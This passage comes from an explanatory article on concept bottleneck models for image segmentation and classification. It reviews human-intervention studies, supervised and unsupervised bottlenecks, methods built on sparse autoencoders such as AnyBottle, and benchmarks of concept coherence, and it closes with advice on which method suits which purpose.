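| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts helped compared with no support, but they were not significantly better than the bare answer in either task. In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. About a third of people never changed any concepts. Without them, accuracy rose to 86%, compared with 79% for the bare answer, a barely significant difference. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who changed concepts may have been more motivated.

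It is less clear whether concepts help people notice a wrong answer. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, 12 people trained in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Those who corrected concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. In the other, 104 Blackjack players, ranging from novices to skilled amateurs, played better when they could see concepts, but being able to change them brought no significant further gain.

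On skin images where participants changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the others. The model was right on 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues conclude that making corrections helped people trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. That conclusion is too strong, because people may have changed concepts on the images where they already disagreed with the model, and an overall agreement rate close to the model's accuracy doesn't mean that they rejected its wrong answers. In Blackjack, people who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, and sometimes trusted it too much.

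Human corrections also worked less well than Koh and colleagues' simulation suggested. They usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's own answers, except with a deliberately weakened Blackjack model.

In half of its design, the skin study added heat maps showing where the model had found each concept. People with the maps were right 81.7% of the time and people without them 75.0%, but with only 12 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance.

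No one appears to have run a comparable study on a bottleneck trained with masks. Neither Losch's work on SSBs nor Yan and colleagues' experiments with EA-CBM include one. Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 25 people about channels trained without masks, but only whether the images that activated each channel most strongly shared a concept and fitted the channel's name. It is therefore unknown whether accurate concept maps help people predict or correct a vision model's mistakes.

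Three papers describe suitable tests with people. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people saw five images with a classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers on seven new images. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a similar test with a control group that saw no explanations. To test debugging, computer science graduate students in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) marked the concepts they thought a classifier shouldn't rely on.

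One group could view street scenes with an SSB's correctly named channel maps, while another group views the same scenes and maps with the names shuffled. Both groups would then identify the objects the network had mislabelled. If they did equally well, the names would not be helping.

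## Deciding between supervised and unsupervised channels

A supervised bottleneck requires someone to choose useful concepts and find masks for them. Losch and colleagues also built an unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB), which requires neither step. Its channels learn from the segmentation task alone, and only one channel in each small group can be active at any position, which pushes each channel to specialise.

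### One active channel per position

The USB goes between two stages of the host, like the SSB. It has $N$ groups, each a 1×1 convolution with $K$ channels. If $z_k$ is the score of channel $k$ at some position, the group passes on

$$u_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}},$$

which is a softmax with a temperature $T$. Suppose a group has three channels with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.1, the first output is above 0.9999 and the others are almost 0.

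Simply setting the highest-scoring channel to 1 and the rest to 0 (argmax) would block training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves such an output unchanged and gives no hint of which way to adjust them. So Losch and colleagues start at a temperature of 1 and lower it during training, which they call annealing:

$$T_t = T_{\text{end}} + (T_{\text{start}} - T_{\text{end}})\left(1 - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{10}.$$

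Here $t$ is the current step and τ is the total number of steps. The temperature falls to about 0.36 after a tenth of the steps, 0.011 halfway through, and 0.01 at the end. (The paper's formula has the starting temperature as its first term, presumably by mistake, since the temperature would then end at 1.) After training, the model uses argmax, so every output is exactly 0 or 1.

The USB and all later stages are trained together on Cityscapes. An SSB has to be frozen during this training so that its channels keep representing the concepts they are named after, but a USB's channels have no assigned names, so it doesn't need to be frozen.

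Losch and colleagues also tried keeping the temperature at 1 and adding a penalty for spreading the output over several channels:

$$R = \frac{0.1}{WH}\sum_{p} H(u(p)), \qquad H(u) = -\sum_k u_k \log u_k,$$

where $p$ runs over the $W \times H$ positions of the grid. The entropy $H$ is 0 when one channel has the whole total. To compare the two methods, they replaced the softmax with argmax in the trained PSPNets. If the later layers had been using the smaller outputs as well, task mIoU would drop.

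| Position | Groups × channels | Entropy penalty, softmax | Entropy penalty, argmax | Annealing, softmax | Annealing, argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 73.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| After stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 74.0% | 36.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| After stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 75.7% | 32.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| After stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 76.0% | 25.8% | 75.8% | 75.5% |

The entropy penalty clearly fails this test, probably because mixed outputs add little to the loss. For example, the outputs 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, which adds only 0.083 to the loss, so training keeps them mixed if that improves the segmentation. A low temperature makes mixed outputs nearly impossible unless the top scores are almost tied.

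### How few channels are enough

Many USB channels were never active on the validation images. With two groups of 50 channels after stage 4, PSPNet used only 14 of the 100. The next table compares the most accurate USB at each position with the 70-channel SSB, and gives the USB's number of active channels in brackets. The unmodified hosts reach 77.6% and 79.6%.

| Position | PSPNet, USB | PSPNet, SSB | MS-OCRNet, USB | MS-OCRNet, SSB |
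|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 3 | 73.3% (60) | 76.4% | 77.4% (48) | 78.2% |
| After stage 4 | 75.5% (14) | 77.4% | 77.5% (11) | 77.8% |
| After stage 5 | | | 78.0% (23) | 77.3% |
| After the pyramid module | 77.5% (40) | 74.7% | | |

Losch and colleagues conclude that around 20 channels are enough to retain full performance in middle and late layers. This slightly overstates the result, because the best networks with 11 to 23 active channels are still 1.6 to 2.2 points below their hosts. The result is still remarkable for so narrow a layer. Two groups of ten channels can produce only 100 different outputs at a position, or 6.6 bits, and telling 19 classes apart takes 4.2 bits.

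This limit probably also explains why the USB does worse after stage 3, where the host's features do not yet identify what each position shows and the later stages need more detail. Extra groups help there. In a sweep with smaller training batches, three groups of 20 channels reached 68.7% after stage 3, compared with 61.8% for one group of 50.

Extra groups also make the layer harder to read. With a single group, exactly one channel is active at each position, so one coloured map can show the whole layer. With two groups, later layers can treat a channel differently depending on which channel is active in the other group.

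### Channels that resemble the answer

USBs matched the 19 Cityscapes classes far better than ordinary layers did. AUiC, which measures how well channels match concepts, rose from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 after stage 4, and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the late layers. Stability, which measures whether a match holds at every cut-off, was about 0.94, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for ordinary layers and SSBs. Outputs of 0 and 1 have high stability almost automatically, so AUiC is more informative. Losch and colleagues conclude that unsupervised bottlenecks improve inspectability much more effectively than forcing specific concepts onto a network.

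A reader might object that this evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The objection has some force, because the match is with the classes the network is trained to output. A layer that copied PSPNet's finished segmentation would have an AUiC of slightly under 0.78 on the same classes without explaining anything.

The unsupervised channels look much like a coarse version of the final segmentation. In an MS-OCRNet with 17 active channels after stage 5, one channel was active on roads, another on buildings, and three others on people, riders and two-wheelers. The maps after stage 4 already showed much the same categories, with rougher outlines. This is useful for finding out how early a network arrives at a class, but much less useful for explaining a mistake. On the construction beacons that PSPNet labelled "person", a USB would probably just show its person channel, while the SSB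 showed skin and feet.

SSBs had the highest AUiC on Broden's wider range of concepts, and after stage 3 they were the only bottlenecks that improved AUiC. The USB's high score after stage 4 also came with lower accuracy. For the AUiC comparison, Losch and colleagues used a single group of 50 channels at that position, and those networks reached a task mIoU of only 72.4% and 75.9%, which is 5.2 and 3.7 points below the hosts. The SSBs lost much less at the same position.

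### Sparse autoencoders as a source of concepts

Many newer label-free bottlenecks take their concepts from the long feature list of a sparse autoencoder. For a list of host activations $x$, a common version computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

where TopK keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Unlike a USB, the autoencoder doesn't learn from the final task, so its features have less reason to copy the output classes.

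*Discover-then-Name* (2024) turned this into a bottleneck by training the autoencoder on CLIP's image features, using CLIP to match each feature to a name from a large vocabulary, and training a classifier on the named features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) selects names more strictly. A multimodal language model names each feature from the pictures that activate it most, and a language model then removes names that refer to something not visible, don't help separate the classes, or describe the background. This filter removes unsuitable names, but it would keep a feature named "beak" that actually responds to branches.

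### How AnyBottle shortens the list

*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, addresses the length of these lists. It starts with 8,192 autoencoder features and an ordinary classifier, the teacher, trained on the same frozen image encoder. It then builds up a short list for a second classifier, the student:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far, using least squares, and record the remaining errors $R$.
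2. Take the 200 pictures with the largest errors, and find the patches that matter to the teacher's answer but not to the student's.
3. Shortlist up to 30 features that are strongly active on those patches in several pictures.
4. Score each shortlisted feature by how well its activations $c_j$ over all the pictures line up with the errors, and add the best one:

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\mathsf T} R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}.$$

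5. Retrain the student and repeat until it is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

Suppose the errors for one class on four pictures are 3, 0, −1 and 0. A feature with a value of 1 on the first picture and 0 on the others scores 3. A feature with a value of 1 on all four scores 2/2 = 1, so the more specific feature is selected. In one run, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition.

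The student trains on randomly shortened versions of the list that always keep the earliest concepts, so it can stop early on easy pictures. It reached 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla with two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts chosen | Accuracy compared with the teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
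| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The method of selecting features matters. Averaged over the six datasets, random selection required 231 concepts instead of 145 and left the student 2.1 points behind the teacher instead of 0.4.

The approach has difficulty with skin lesions. It needed 447 concepts for seven classes, and the student was 12.4 points behind before the researchers adapted the autoencoder to skin images. The loop can't choose a concept that the autoencoder hasn't learned. Doctors already have a vocabulary for such images, so a supervised list may well be shorter and easier to check.

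The strength of each activation also carries a lot of information. When activations were limited to yes or no, the list grew from 34 to 90 concepts on Imagenette and from 166 to 335 on Flowers-102. In a supervised bottleneck, this dependence on graded values would be a reason to test for leakage.

Because the list of chosen features is short, an automated agent can study each one for up to 25 rounds, generating and editing pictures to see what changes the feature's activation. The agent still makes mistakes. For example, it named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle", although several of the pictures that activated it seem to show chainsaw handles. The student also copies any shortcut the teacher uses, because it is trained to match the teacher.

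### How coherent the discovered concepts are

Alshami and colleagues tested five label-free bottlenecks in the second half of *CBM-Bench*. Three use sparse autoencoders: DN-CBM (from *Discover-then-Name*), MSAE and CFM. The last two are newer and use a nested ("Matryoshka") design, in which a short list of features has to give a rough reconstruction by itself and longer lists add detail. The other two bottlenecks are SALF-CBM (from Benou and Riklin Raviv) and D-CBM, which groups similar image segments.

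To measure coherence, the researchers took the regions that activated a concept in different pictures and calculated how similar they were, as an average cosine similarity between their features in another vision network. To find mixed concepts, they took the 15 pictures that activated each concept most and checked whether the active regions fell into clearly separate clusters. These are the results on 5,000 everyday photographs:

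| Model | Coherence | Share of concepts that look mixed |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 0.27 | 33% |
| MSAE | 0.35 | 39% |
| D-CBM | 0.19 | 38% |
| DN-CBM | 0.19 | 62% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.16 | 65% |

The nested autoencoders do best overall, but even in CFM a third of the concepts look mixed. The shares depend on a fairly low threshold for calling clusters separate, and fall when it rises.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On an older score, which uses a vision-language model to describe the regions in words, all five models were highly polysemantic, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst. Alshami and colleagues prefer their own visual score because it correlated better with human judgements (0.51, compared with 0.18 for the older score) in a study with 45 participants and 60 concepts. This supports their choice, but two people who worked on the benchmark also helped to develop CFM, so an independent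 test would be valuable. The p-value of 0.002 reported for the older score is also puzzling, because a correlation of 0.18 across 60 concepts would not normally be significant.

These models also activate many concepts per picture, even though they are called sparse. On pictures of animals and vehicles, DN-CBM averaged 616 active concepts per picture, MSAE 256 and CFM 85, all more than the 70 concepts in the SSB's entire list.

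An autoencoder may also split one human concept over several features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measured this by matching each annotated concept to a group of features and counting the concept as present if any of them was active. Suppose 100 pictures show a wheel. One feature is active on 50 of them and on 5 pictures without a wheel. A second feature is active on 40 of the remaining wheel pictures and on 5 different pictures without a wheel. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is 0.65 for the first feature alone and 0.90 for the two together. In the paper's experiments, groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did, so an engineer who checks only the feature named "wheel" could miss many wheels.

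Klotz and colleagues then used pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute to test whether the matched features switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on this test. Moderate sizes gave the best balance, so adding features is not a reliable way to get cleaner concepts.

### The case for each approach

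The best argument for supervision is that people can measure how well a channel matches its name. If a channel trained on wheels misses half of them, people can find the error by checking it against the annotated masks, whereas an unsupervised channel that misses half the wheels may just be a channel for something else. A fixed list of concepts also lets engineers compare two versions of a network concept by concept, which is harder with discovered channels because they may change with every retraining.

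The best argument against supervision is that nobody knows in advance which concepts a network can both represent well and use for its task. Losch and colleagues make this point, and the SSB's AUiC of at most 0.2 on Broden supports it. A hand-picked list can also omit something essential, as theirs did with traffic signs. Label-free methods don't need masks for training and can find concepts that nobody thought to list. They don't eliminate the need for annotation, though, because Losch and colleagues still needed masks to show that the USB channels matched any concepts.

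Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at detecting or changing known ones. "Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if the concept is familiar.

Peng and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from language models. They cite a comparison on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They explain that the features can't contain more information than the activations they are computed from. The same reasoning applies to images, so someone who already wants a wheel detector and has wheel masks has little reason to search for one among thousands of unnamed features.

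### Choosing by purpose, knowledge and masks

| Purpose | Are the concepts known? | Available masks | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check parts or materials in a segmentation network | Yes | Enough for training and testing | SSB |
| Check parts in an image classifier | Yes | About 5% of the training pictures, plus image-level labels for all | EA-CBM |
| Check parts without masks for training | Yes | A small test set made by people | Train on machine-made masks, test on the human ones |
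| Find out what a classifier relies on | No | None | AnyBottle or a similar method, with people checking the names |
| See how early a segmentation network settles on a class | Yes, the output classes | The usual class labels | USB in a middle or late layer |

For a system that could hurt someone, a test set of human masks is worth paying for in every row.

People often know only some of the relevant concepts, in which case it makes sense to use both approaches in turn. An engineer could first run a label-free method on the pictures the network gets wrong, then check the few dozen concepts it finds for any missing from the supervised list. For the construction beacons, a missing concept might be orange and white stripes. People would then mark the stripes in a set of street scenes, and the stripes would get their own channel, whose accuracy anyone could measure.

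Some methods combine the two in a single model. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose features are given concepts fixed beforehand. Losch and colleagues suggest putting several bottlenecks into one network. With an SSB after stage 4 and a USB after stage 5, for example, an engineer could see wheels and windows in one layer and "building" in the next, and would know roughly where the network lost the parked van.
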